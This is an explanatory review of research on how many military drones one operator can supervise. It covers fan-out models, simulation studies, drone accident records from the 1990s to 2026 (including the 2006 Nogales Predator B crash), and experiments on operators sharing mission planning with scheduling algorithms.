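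The "unnoticed" waiting may also include waits that participants had noticed. The researchers reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, screenshots and notes. They counted a wait as interaction if the participant had selected that drone, and as a queue if the participant was busy with another drone and then moved promptly to this one. All other waits counted as a loss of awareness, even if the participant knew that a drone was circling and decided to leave it there. Missing a target also added a fixed 30 seconds of waiting, and missing a required damage check added 45.

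Even so, some lapses were clear. Participants tried to fire because the timeline showed that a target was due, then found the drone circling over a different target. One participant in effect gave up on a drone, leaving it circling for more than seven minutes so that it missed its three remaining targets, but did well with at least two of the others. Another overloaded participant tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with all of them until he gave up on one, after which the other three improved sharply. Sacrificing a drone may therefore be a sensible response to overload, although a formula that counts drones under control does not account for it.

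Mitchell and colleagues concluded from the unnoticed problems that there will always be a clear limit to the number of vehicles one person can supervise, because more autonomy can shorten queues and interactions but cannot eliminate lapses of awareness. The limit is real for any given drone, but it can rise as drones improve. Under their own formula, one person can supervise nearly twice as many drones if each needs help half as often, even if each lapse lasts just as long.

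### Why the recommendations made things worse

In the harder session, the display with recommendations was the worst at keeping people aware of what was happening, though the researchers had expected it to be one of the best. People using it scored lower than those with automatic firing, and their drones spent longer waiting unnoticed.

The trouble came from a button that participants could use to ask headquarters to move a target's deadline. Headquarters nearly always agreed if the request came 15 minutes ahead and never agreed at the last moment. The display kept highlighting busy periods far in the future and suggesting that participants use the button to spread out the work. Accepting a suggestion solved one conflict but often created another, since delaying one target changed when the drone would reach all its later ones. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the whole schedule.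 Some kept asking for a delay until the last moment, when they had almost no chance of getting it.

Meanwhile they stopped looking at the map, and several flew their drones through dangerous areas clearly shown on it. People with the plain text table did better than expected, partly because the table forced them to keep checking the clock on the map screen. They also used the delay button only for deadlines they were about to miss, never to rearrange the schedule further ahead.

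The comparison between the easier and harder sessions is fairly solid, because all 12 participants did both and nearly every measure got worse in the harder one. The comparison between displays is much weaker. Only three people used each display, so one unusually slow person would make up a third of a group, and the overall effect of the display on the score fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers singled out the recommending display after seeing that its results looked odd. They corrected for making several comparisons, but that does not make such small groups representative.

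The researchers' observations of participants make their explanation believable, and the participants given recommendations did request the most delays. But the finding is about one design, as Mitchell and colleagues recognized. They pointed out that their display did not limit how many busy periods it highlighted or show how uncertain its predictions were. A display that showed only the next five minutes might have helped.

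Automatic firing gave the best scores and the shortest waits, but it may have led to more strikes on cancelled targets. Headquarters cancelled some targets partway through the scenarios, and participants' drones destroyed eight of these, seven in the harder session. The groups with automatic firing and with the text table made more of these errors than the other two, although the numbers were too small to show a reliable difference. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that people with the table were too busy, while those with automatic firing had come to think of firing as the computer's job. They preferred the plain timeline overall because it was the only display without a serious drawback.

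The two groups compared different things, so the good results with exception, which Cummings and Mitchell also reported in 2006, do not necessarily contradict Heath Ruff's finding in favour of consent. Mitchell and colleagues treated their recommending display as the nearest equivalent to consent and left out level 5, which is consent itself. The display's recommendations concerned the schedule, and participants still had to arm and fire every weapon by hand. Participants with automatic firing had less to do, as well as a different kind of authority over the computer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against consent as such, though it suggests that an aid can add more work than it removes.

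### Comparing nine results

In 2007, the MIT group's *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compared nine results from earlier experiments. Besides the results from Ruff, Dunlap and the laboratory itself, it included three from Dixon and colleagues, who had tested whether one person could do the work of a two-person crew on small drones like the Shadow, first without help, then with an autopilot and then with audible alerts. It also included studies by Lewis and colleagues of munitions that search an area for targets, and by Hilburn and colleagues of air traffic controllers.

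The table shows the levels of automation that the group assigned afterwards. Some are ranges, partly because the group merged several of Sheridan's ten levels. The table leaves out the innermost control loop, which was automatic throughout.

| Study | Vehicles | Level in navigation | Level in managing the mission | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no aids | Small drones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
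| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | Small drones | 4–5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, alerts | Small drones | 1 | 4–5 | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Drones | 4–6 | 4–5 | 4 |
| Dunlap | Armed drones | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4 |
| Cummings and colleagues | Armed drones | 4–5 | 3–5 | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues | Search munitions | 7–10 | 4–6 | 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Tomahawk missiles | 7–10 | 4–5 | 12 |
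| Hilburn and colleagues | Aircraft with pilots on board | 6 | Not applicable | 11 |

One person can control more vehicles when more of the work is automated, especially navigation. With some automated help in both navigation and the mission, the results cluster at four or five vehicles. They reach eight or more only where people hardly have to navigate.

But the vehicles differ between the studies as well as the automation. The results of eight and 12 both come from one-way weapons, which leave a supervisor little time or fuel to do anything except pick targets. Air traffic controllers have a pilot in every aircraft. The Tomahawk operators had about the same help with the mission as Ruff's participants but controlled three times as many vehicles, so some other difference between the tasks must have mattered a great deal.

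The nine rows also cover only seven separate studies, and the entries do not all mean the same thing. Dunlap tested up to eight drones and then chose four for the final design. The five for Cummings and colleagues is an estimate that draws on the experiment in which people controlled no more than four drones. Lewis and colleagues assumed that the munitions could detect targets and decide among themselves which should attack, but no munition in service could yet do this. The MIT group did not claim that a given level of automation lets one person control a given number of vehicles, and its table would not support that claim.

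### The cost of an extra drone

A count of vehicles also doesn't measure whether the mission goes well. Most of the nine results relied on an expert observer's judgement of mission performance, which is hard to compare across tasks. Giving only a maximum implies that every smaller number is equally good, although a commander with too few drones would presumably miss targets.

Cummings, Carl Nehme and Crandall tried to deal with this by estimating the cost of an entire mission. They added the costs of missed targets and delays caused by the operator to operating costs such as fuel. They then combined experimental data with a computer search for good plans to estimate how the total would change with the number of drones. For a mission against air defences, the best number was between two and four, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five.

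The group calculated one curve for a perfect operator and another for a realistic one who hesitates, misunderstands and gets overloaded. The gap between the curves shows how much human limitations affect the result, which is more useful to a designer than a single maximum number of drones. The best number of drones depends on the costs entered in the model. If a missed target costs ten times as much as a drone's fuel, it may be worth sending another drone even if the operator handles all of them slightly worse.

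These models also dealt with identical drones. In reality an operator might have two drones filming from high altitude and a third flying low among buildings. The fan-out calculation extends easily to such a mixture. A drone that needs one minute of attention after every ten takes up about 9 per cent of the operator's time, and one that needs a minute after every two takes up a third. Three of the first kind and two of the second would leave the operator with about 6 per cent of their time free.

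This arithmetic leaves out the effort of switching from one kind of drone or task to another. In 2007 the MIT group knew of no experiments in which one operator controlled different kinds of drones. The group suspected that the variety of vehicles and tasks might limit an operator more than the number of them, and Nehme was among those beginning to study the problem. If the suspicion is right, a limit measured with identical drones will usually be too high for a mixed team.

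### Testing the formulas

Researchers could check the formulas by giving people different numbers of vehicles and seeing where performance stopped improving. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, did this with 12 people and simulated robots in a maze. The robots had eight minutes to find objects and carry them out before the maze "blew up", destroying anything still inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for the work of interpreting video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

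Each person did the task with two, four, six and eight robots. Larger teams collected more objects, but the gain levelled off at six robots. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best number was therefore four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

Crandall and Cummings then asked whether four methods could have predicted this from measurements of a team of just one size. None did so consistently:

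- A method that simply counted how many robots were active on average gave higher answers for larger teams. It came close only when the measurements came from eight robots.
- The original fan-out formula had the same fault, and gave answers in the right range only from measurements of six or eight robots.
- The formula with wait time gave much the same answer whatever the team size, but the answer was too low.
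- A method that also measured how well the robots performed, both with and without attention, predicted three robots from three of the team sizes and five from the other.

The original formula failed because neglect time, which had looked like a property of the vehicle, depended on how busy the operator was. Interaction time hardly changed between small and large teams of robots, but neglect time was much longer in large teams. People with only two robots had time to change a robot's route before it needed help, and often did. With eight robots, they left each one alone for longer and sent it deeper into the maze. An engineer who tested a new drone with one attentive operator would therefore measure a short neglect time and conclude that nobody could manage many of them.

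Adding the waits seems to have cancelled out much of this error, which supports Cummings and Mitchell's correction. Still, an estimate that is consistently too low could lead a buyer to hire more operators than necessary.

### Simulating the operator

Averages leave out much of what matters in such a team. An operator may cope easily for seven minutes and then lose three robots in the final minute, when they all need help at once. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme therefore replaced the formulas with a simulation that steps through a mission one event at a time.

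They built it from recordings of people doing the maze task. The recordings showed how long people took to choose a robot, which one they chose, what happened to it while they worked on it and what it did after they left. The simulation runs in a loop:

1. It picks a recorded delay before the imaginary operator chooses a robot. The other robots carry on in the meantime.
2. It chooses a robot in the way that people did in similar situations.
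3. It picks a recorded interaction with a robot in the same condition, and moves the clock forward by the time this took.
4. It picks a recording of what such a robot did when left alone, and returns to the first step.

At each step, the simulation gives more weight to recordings from about the same point in the mission, because people behave differently when time is running out. Thousands of runs show the range of likely results. Queues form whenever several robots need help at once, so the model does not need a separate term for them.

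Crandall and colleagues tested this with 64 people, in four groups of 16. The first group had no aids. The second had software that suggested two possible cities on the map and was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The third had robots that chose their own destinations unless the operator vetoed the choice within 15 seconds, and the fourth had both aids. Only the group with both aids collected significantly more objects than the group with no aids.

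The researchers built the simulation from the data of the group without aids. It reproduced that group's results closely, though it slightly overestimated the losses in larger teams. Because the model was built from the same people's data, the real test was to predict the other groups' results. To model the map software, the researchers first had to measure in a separate test how long people took with it, and then shortened the recorded searches accordingly. According to the project's final report, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), the simulation predicted the effects of both aids reasonably well. The simulation reduces the number of experiments a designer needs, but some are still necessary.

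In a harder test, the researchers tried to change how people divided their attention. People with eight robots could have left two outside the maze and done about as well as with six, but only three of 16 did so. Most sent in too many robots towards the end and then had to hurry them out without objects, which suggests that people do not readily recognise their own limits.

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) used the simulation to search for a better order in which to help the robots. The simulation predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed the best order. Twelve new participants then tried three arrangements. In one they chose robots freely, in another the computer recommended a robot, and in the third the computer chose.

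The first predictions were wrong because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive. People could find a city on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20, which raised their scores. After the researchers corrected for this, the simulation predicted too many objects when the computer chose the robot. People took about 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction, apparently because they had not picked the robot themselves and had to work out what it was doing. This delay cancelled the expected benefit, and the three arrangements produced no significant difference in score.

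When Crandall and colleagues put the longer interactions into the simulation, its predictions matched the results again, but they were now using measurements from the same arrangement whose results they had wanted to predict. They concluded that such a model should guide operators but leave the choice to them. This is sensible because the predictions went wrong so easily, although people in this experiment did no better with recommendations than without them.

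## Why large military drones crashed, 1995 to 2026

In the 1990s and 2000s, Predator drones crashed far more often than fighter jets, even though each Predator had a crew of two, who by any fan-out formula had plenty of attention to spare. Fan-out models are based on how often a drone needs its operator and treat it as otherwise working, but real military drones often failed in other ways.

### Accident rates

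The US armed forces rank accidents by cost and injury. Class A accidents, the most serious, destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $2.5 million. Accident rates are usually given as Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours, excluding aircraft lost to enemy fire.

The Washington Post published the earliest figures in the table below in 2014, after a long review of military crash records. The 2011 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. The later figures come from two Air Force Times articles, *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) and *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

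| Aircraft | Period | Class A accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | First twelve years | 13.7 |
| Predator | 2009 to 2014 | 4.79 |
| Reaper | Five years to 2014 | 3.17 |
| Reaper | Fiscal 2017 | 1.4 |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2011 | 3.8 |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 |
| F-16 fighter | Five years to 2014 | 1.96 |
| F-15 fighter | Five years to 2014 | 1.47 |
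| All crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 |

The Predator's accident rate fell by about two-thirds. In 2017 the Reaper, its larger successor, had four accidents in 292,000 hours, a slightly lower rate than the F-15's average a few years earlier. The Global Hawk, an unarmed high-altitude drone, also had a high accident rate at first, but it had only one Class A accident from 2012 to 2017, while its flight hours nearly tripled.

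The rise to 2.91 in 2023 could be due to chance, because it comes from only nine accidents in what must have been about 310,000 hours. The Reaper alone had four accidents in 2017 over a similar number of hours. If the risk had stayed the same, a gap that wide would still appear by chance about one time in four.

The Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, can't go in the table because its accident rate in the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* combines Classes A to C. That rate rose and fell as new versions arrived, without much of a trend, and did not improve when crews later flew 30 per cent fewer hours. For Class A alone, Army aviation averaged 0.84 accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2019 to 2023, according to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025).

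Comparisons over time are also imperfect because the Class A threshold has risen. It was $1 million in 2004, so a $1.5 million repair bill that counted then would not count now. This probably explains little of the Predator's improvement, since a crash that destroys the aircraft counts whatever the cost.

The problem is worse with cheap drones. Kevin Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gathered the early military records in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004). He reported that a Shadow cost $325,000, less than a third of the Class A threshold at the time. The Army's rules also put any destroyed aircraft in Class A, but until shortly before 2004 the Army classed its drones as vehicles and treated their accidents like ground-vehicle accidents. A service could therefore lose a whole fleet of small drones with little effect on its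 Class A rate. Investigators also spent less effort on these accidents, because a cheap aircraft did not seem to warrant a full inquiry.

Crash rates per flight hour make aircraft that fly long missions look safer than crash rates per flight do. A Reaper can fly for 19 hours with one take-off and one landing, while a fighter flying two-hour sorties makes nine or ten landings in the same time. If both crashed at the same rate per hour, the Reaper would crash nine or ten times as often per flight.

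### How many crashes involved human error

Estimates of the human role in drone accidents vary widely. Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005) cites a 2003 Pentagon reliability study that found human error in 17 per cent of drone accidents, other studies that put the figure between 34 and 51 per cent, and an Air Force study that found human factors in 60.2 per cent.

Williams used the records the services would release: 74 Army accidents from 1989 to 2004, 239 accidents of the Navy's Pioneer drone from 1986 to 2002, and summaries of 15 Class A accidents in the Air Force from 1999 to 2003. Some entries were a single sentence. He first sorted the accidents into human factors, maintenance, aircraft faults and those he could not classify. An accident could fall into more than one category. He then sorted the human-factors accidents by type, such as a missed procedure, a poor display or an alarm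 that failed to alert the crew. He relied on the causes stated in the records, the opinions of safety staff and his own judgement.

Human factors played a part in 21 per cent of accidents involving the Shadow, 47 per cent of those involving the Hunter (a larger Army drone), and 68 per cent of those involving the Predator. The Predator figure is based on at most 15 crashes. For most of the aircraft types, mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than people did. Williams counted bad displays as human factors, so these percentages do not measure how often the pilot was to blame.

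Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues examined 221 drone accidents across the US armed services from 1994 to 2003 and found human factors in 133, or 60.2 per cent. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers crew errors, working conditions, supervision and the decisions of the wider organisation. Because HFACS includes organisational decisions such as purchasing policy, it finds human causes in more accidents than a system that considers only the crew.

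But the method can't account for all of the difference. An Army laboratory applied a modified version of the same system to 56 Army drone accidents and found human error in only 18, or 32 per cent. The type of aircraft and the judgement of the person reading the accident file probably matter too.

Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, looked for failures that tended to occur together in 95 Predator accidents and lesser incidents from fiscal 1997 to 2005, on the theory that accidents follow recurring patterns. A designer can do more with a pattern, such as a certain kind of display fault that often precedes a certain kind of mistake, than with a count of cases attributed to human error.

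The Washington Post's review covered the longest period after 2001. Its reporters obtained tens of thousands of pages of investigation files and counted more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones. They described four recurring problems: pilot error, mechanical defects, unreliable radio links, and crews' limited ability to detect trouble around the aircraft. Radio links failed in more than a quarter of the crashes they examined. In one accident, the pilot did not realise the Predator was flying upside down.

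*Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2021) lists the loss of natural sensing first among the difficulties of remote piloting. The list also includes control by radio link, the layout of the control station and handing over control in flight. A pilot on the ground cannot feel the aircraft tilt or vibrate and usually cannot hear its engine, so any information that the designers leave off the screen may not reach the pilot.

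Williams found that before one Hunter accident, a member of the ground crew had switched off the autopilot. The control station had no display to show this, and the pilot, who was used to having the autopilot on, did not notice, which contributed to the accident. Williams concluded that a study of the controls and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents.

In 1996, Air Force scientific advisers called the link between operator and machine the greatest deficiency in drone design, according to Williams's 2006 paper, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*. The paper focuses on three problems: controls that do not match the aircraft's movement, transfers of control from one place to another, and the automation of flight control.

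### The crash near Nogales

The second of those problems destroyed a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, early on 25 April 2006. The Predator B is the same type of aircraft as the Reaper, but this one was unarmed and belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which was using it to watch the Mexican border. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened.

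The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console. Both consoles had the same levers, but a lever's function depended on whether its console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. When a console was controlling the aircraft, one lever controlled the fuel valve. The engine ran when this lever was forward and shut down when it was in the middle. When a console was controlling the camera, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators normally left it in the middle to lock the setting.

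The accident then took five steps:

1. The pilot's console froze. These consoles had locked up repeatedly before, and nobody had cured the fault.
2. The pilot switched control to the camera console. The checklist required him to match its levers to those on his own console first, but he was in a hurry and did not.
3. The iris lever, still in the middle position, became the fuel lever and stopped the engine.
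4. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He cut the radio link on purpose, because the aircraft's program for a lost link would make it climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until he could restore contact.
5. The aircraft could not climb without an engine. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and he never regained contact.

The NTSB said the causes included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours. The NTSB also cited the repeated lock-ups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's poor oversight of its drone programme.

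The checklist was the only safeguard against a camera setting stopping the engine, and the pilot needed it when he was most likely to rush. A pilot on board would have heard the engine stop, but this one had to work it out from his instruments, which a busy operator checks only now and then. His response was reasonable for the problem he thought he had, but it relied on an automatic procedure that needed a working engine.

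Signal delay, often a problem with drones, probably mattered little here because the pilot had a direct radio link. It matters much more over a satellite link, where a second or more can pass between moving the stick and seeing the aircraft respond. For this reason, Predators and Reapers flown from the United States had separate crews near the runway to take off and land over a direct link, which added two transfers of control to each mission.

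Carrigan, Long and colleagues at Cummings's laboratory also examined the crash, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. They traced the direct cause to the failed display and the botched transfer, then used HFACS to identify many "latent errors", or existing weaknesses in the equipment or the organisation, that the NTSB had not addressed. An analyst who searches any organisation after a crash will probably find some of these, so a longer list is not always a better explanation. In this case, the most useful remedy would fairly obviously have been software that blocked the transfer of control until the levers matched. It would then have mattered much less whether the pilot was hurried, inexperienced or alone.

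### Did automatic landing prevent crashes?

Landing was the hardest part of flying many early drones. The Hunter's crew included an external pilot, who stood beside the runway and flew the aircraft by sight with a controller much like those used for model aircraft. When the aircraft flew towards him, left and right on the controller were reversed from his point of view. Of the Hunter's 15 accidents involving human factors, seven happened during landing, and in three more the external pilot made an error at take-off.

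The Shadow needed no external pilot because a launcher put it into the air and an automatic system landed it, usually without help from the crew. Williams's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Without the ten take-off and landing accidents, the Hunter would have had 22 accidents, five of them involving human factors. That is 23 per cent, almost the same as the Shadow's 21 per cent.

This is good evidence that automatic landing removes a particular kind of human error, but much weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Williams had to add a category to the Shadow's accidents for failures of the landing system itself. The share of accidents involving human error can also fall because more engines fail. Without the flight hours for each aircraft, we can't tell from these figures whether the Shadow crashed less often than the Hunter.

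A broader version of the same argument compares the Army with the Air Force. Air Force pilots, who had trained on crewed aircraft, landed Predators by hand using the nose camera. The Army mostly used enlisted soldiers who were not pilots, and gave them automatic landing on the Shadow and later on the Gray Eagle. If human factors contributed to 68 per cent of Predator accidents but only 21 per cent of Shadow accidents, the automatic system may seem to have done better than the trained pilots.

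This comparison has serious problems as a natural experiment. The Shadow weighed 330 pounds and made short reconnaissance flights, while the Predator was several times heavier, carried missiles and was often controlled by satellite from another continent. The crews had different training, and the records cover different years. Williams's Air Force data also covered only Class A accidents, while the Army data also included much less serious ones. If minor accidents are more often mechanical, the share of Army accidents attributed to human error would look lower even with identical aircraft and crews.

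The Shadow's later history also shows that automatic landing was not the only influence on human error. According to the U.S. Army, human error accounted for 17 per cent of the aircraft's accidents in fiscal 2016 to 2018 and 40 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 2021. The Shadow landed automatically throughout, but its crews were flying fewer hours, and its rate of Class B and C accidents nearly doubled. Lack of practice seems a likely cause, because soldiers still had to do everything that was not automated.

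A cleaner comparison would follow one type of aircraft before and after it gained automatic landing. The Reaper gained it, but its crews and hardware were changing too. Air Force Times reported that drone accident rates fell sharply as operators got more practice and flew more hours, while an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center told Air & Space Forces Magazine that better design and re-engineering were responsible. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on whether landing is automatic. Automatic landing probably prevented crashes, especially where it replaced an external pilot, but the difference between the services doesn't show how large the benefit was.

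Pilots resisted automatic landing. The MIT group regarded their insistence on flying by hand as cultural, and the Air Force did choose people whose training and standing rested on their skill at the controls. Pilots also had practical reasons for caution. The early landing systems sometimes failed. The Shadow's crew could not see their aircraft as it landed, either directly or through a camera, and had to wait for someone outside to tell them it had touched down before they stopped the engine. A pilot responsible for an expensive armed aircraft might reasonably want more control than that. A pilot who never lands by hand will also be out of practice when the automatic system fails, as usually happens when a skill is automated. Even so, the Hunter's record suggests that landing by hand was itself a large risk, and the objections are better reasons to improve an automatic system than to do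 without one.

### Recent Reaper losses

Better landing methods do not prevent crashes caused by engine failure. The Air Force lost a Reaper on 31 August 2025 in the Central Command region, which includes the Middle East, while a crew in South Dakota was flying it. The U.S. Air Force describes the loss in its *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, which Air Combat Command made public on 13 August 2026 in *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026).

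The aircraft was returning to base after a normal 19-hour mission when its recorded fuel flow jumped from 163 to 280 pounds an hour and then stuck at 235. The engine stopped producing power. Automatic restart attempts five seconds and nearly six minutes after the failure were both unsuccessful. About a minute after the second, the crew went through their checklist and tried a manual restart, which also failed, and then tried another on their own initiative. A liaison officer advised them to land as softly as they could to save the aircraft, and they chose a flat, isolated patch of ground to land on. Personnel recovered the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest, a loss of $23.6 million.

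The board blamed a chafed wire inside the unit that regulates fuel. Like the pilot at Nogales, this crew had lost engine power, but they knew what had happened and used their checklist. This did not change the outcome, because they could not repair the wire from the control station.

Two other recent losses also began with mechanical failures. In December 2024 a Reaper's propeller came off over the Mediterranean, and the crew spent 16 minutes on checklists before bringing the aircraft down in the sea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The U.S. Air Force board found that a coupling had failed, but could not determine why without the wreckage. After a Reaper was lost in November 2023, investigators narrowed a fuel control fault to two possibilities, but they also lacked the wreckage needed to decide between them,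 according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4226, Wednesday 29 November 2023*.

Air Force reports going back to 2021 cover 12 Reapers lost in accidents and still attribute some of the losses to pilots and others to mechanical failure, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*. Enemy fire has since become the greater danger. At least 16 Reapers came down over Iran, and seven more came down over Yemen in the spring of 2025.

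In 2023, a bad year for drones, the Air Force's crewed aircraft also had their highest accident rate since 2020. Across the US military, the rate of severe accidents was 55 per cent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, according to PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The Pentagon set up a task force in January 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* reported that the numbers were already falling by then. The Air Force had its fewest Class A accidents in a decade in 2025, and its preliminary rate for 2026 was even lower. Its drones had three Class A accidents in 2025 up to early August.

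The Reaper lost in August 2025 was on its first flight after an engine change. Task & Purpose reported that Air Force rules require a test flight afterward for most crewed aircraft but not for Reapers, and that this one had passed only engine runs on the ground. The board found no evidence that the engine change had damaged the wire or that maintenance procedures contributed. A test flight might have missed the fault, because the engine ran normally for 19 hours before it failed.

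## Planning shared between an operator and an algorithm, 2008 to 2026

A drone with a reliable autopilot still needs a destination. An operator with one drone and a short list of targets can plan the route on a map, but planning for several drones quickly becomes too hard. There are more than a million ways to divide ten tasks among four drones, even before deciding the order in which each drone does its tasks. The best plan also changes whenever a new target appears or a drone has to refuel.

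An algorithm can search through such plans in seconds, but it compares them only by a formula its designers wrote in advance, called the objective function. The formula might add points for each target tracked and subtract points for each minute of flying. Anything the designers left out has no effect on the comparison, even if it is obvious to the operator. Engineers call such a planner brittle because it can fail badly in situations its designers did not foresee. In the late 2000s, Cummings's laboratory began testing ways for an operator and a planner to make up for each other's weaknesses.

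### How vehicles bid for tasks

Most of this work used a simulator called OPS-USERS, in which one operator supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The vehicles searched for hidden, moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe how it worked:

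1. The operator marks areas to search. When a vehicle detects a target, the operator looks at the sensor image, labels the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority.
2. Each vehicle's computer picks the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan. Its bid for a task is the amount by which that task would raise the score.
3. The vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder gets the task. They repeat this until no two vehicles claim the same task.
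4. A planner at the ground station predicts how the vehicles would bid on an updated list of tasks. If the resulting plan scores at least 5 per cent better than the current one, a button flashes green and a sound plays.
5. The operator opens a screen that compares the two plans, then accepts the new one, rejects it or edits it. Dragging in a task that the plan omits makes the computer look for a plan that includes it.
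6. The vehicles carry out the approved tasks. They can swap tasks among themselves without asking, and they carry on if the radio link fails.

The operator therefore decides which tasks to do, but cannot order a particular vehicle to do a particular task. The list of tasks and every missile launch require the operator's consent, while the division of work among the vehicles is almost fully automatic.

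In a 2012 experiment summarised in the Humans and Automation Laboratory's reports, human guidance improved the performance of such a planner by up to 50 per cent, although it did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. The laboratory also compared an optimisation algorithm with the rules of thumb that experienced crews use to schedule aircraft on a carrier's deck. The crews' rules often produced better schedules but were often more cautious.

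### A best plan that is wrong

A plan can be correct by the planner's formula and still be the wrong choice. In this example, two drones have to look at a bridge, a road and a wood. The table gives the flying time in minutes.

| From | To the bridge | To the road | To the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Drone 2 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| The bridge | – | 7 | 14 |
| The road | 7 | – | 8 |

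The formula minimizes total flying time, so each task goes to the drone that needs the fewest extra minutes to do it. Drone 1 gets the bridge. From there it would need seven minutes to reach the road or 14 to reach the wood. Drone 2 can reach the road in three minutes and the wood in another eight, so it gets both. The total is 15 minutes, and no other plan is shorter.

But the operator has just heard that fog will cover the wood in ten minutes, and drone 2 is not due there for 11 minutes. The best plan is now to send drone 2 straight to the wood, which takes nine minutes, and have drone 1 do the bridge and then the road, which takes 11. The flying time totals 20 minutes, so the planner scores this plan as much worse. If the operator imposed it anyway, the planner would probably keep recommending a switch back to the first plan.

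The operator could instead change the formula so that it adds the arrival time at the wood, multiplied by a weight *w*. The formula then gives 15 + 11*w* for the first plan and 20 + 9*w* for the second, so the planner chooses the second only if *w* is greater than 2.5. An operator who sets the weight at 2 to mark the wood as urgent still gets the wrong plan. Weights are an awkward way to express a deadline, and people under time pressure have little chance to find a value that works.

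### How often the planner should ask for approval

The planner could produce a new schedule every few seconds, far faster than anyone could consider them. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) therefore tested prompts at intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Participants could also open the comparison screen whenever they liked. More frequent prompts made participants busier and led the vehicles to achieve less.

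At least a third of participants ignored the prompts and replanned on their own schedule, and people generally could not wait the full 120 seconds. Cummings and colleagues found that those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their own workload and accomplished less with the vehicles than those who followed the planner's timing. Video game players tended to follow the planner's timing, while people with negative attitudes to drones tended to do worse.

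Participants chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts, so the results don't establish that operators should simply follow them. Someone who is already struggling will see more problems on the map and replan more often to fix them. Some participants also had reasons to distrust the planner. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) reports that about 35 per cent of participants were frustrated by it, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

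In a later experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 people set the interval between prompts themselves. They could turn a dial to anything from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, one starting with the dial at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120. The intervals in the table exclude people who switched the prompts off.

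| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Median interval over the session | Median interval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 68.5 seconds |

People tended to stay near whatever interval they started with, even though they could change it with one turn of a dial. Operators will therefore often keep the default that a designer chooses.

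With the dial, participants were about equally busy in all three sessions, unlike when the researchers fixed the interval, but their performance still differed. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the interval started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most when it started at 45. Clare and colleagues took this as further evidence that rapid prompting is harmful.

The mechanism is unclear, though. People opened the comparison screen about equally often regardless of the starting interval, and the average interval they set did not correlate with any measure of performance. Perhaps the flashing button and the sound interrupted people even when they did not respond. The sessions also used different scenarios, which may have differed slightly in difficulty. Forty-five seconds is therefore a reasonable setting for this simulator, but the experiment gives little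 reason to use it elsewhere.

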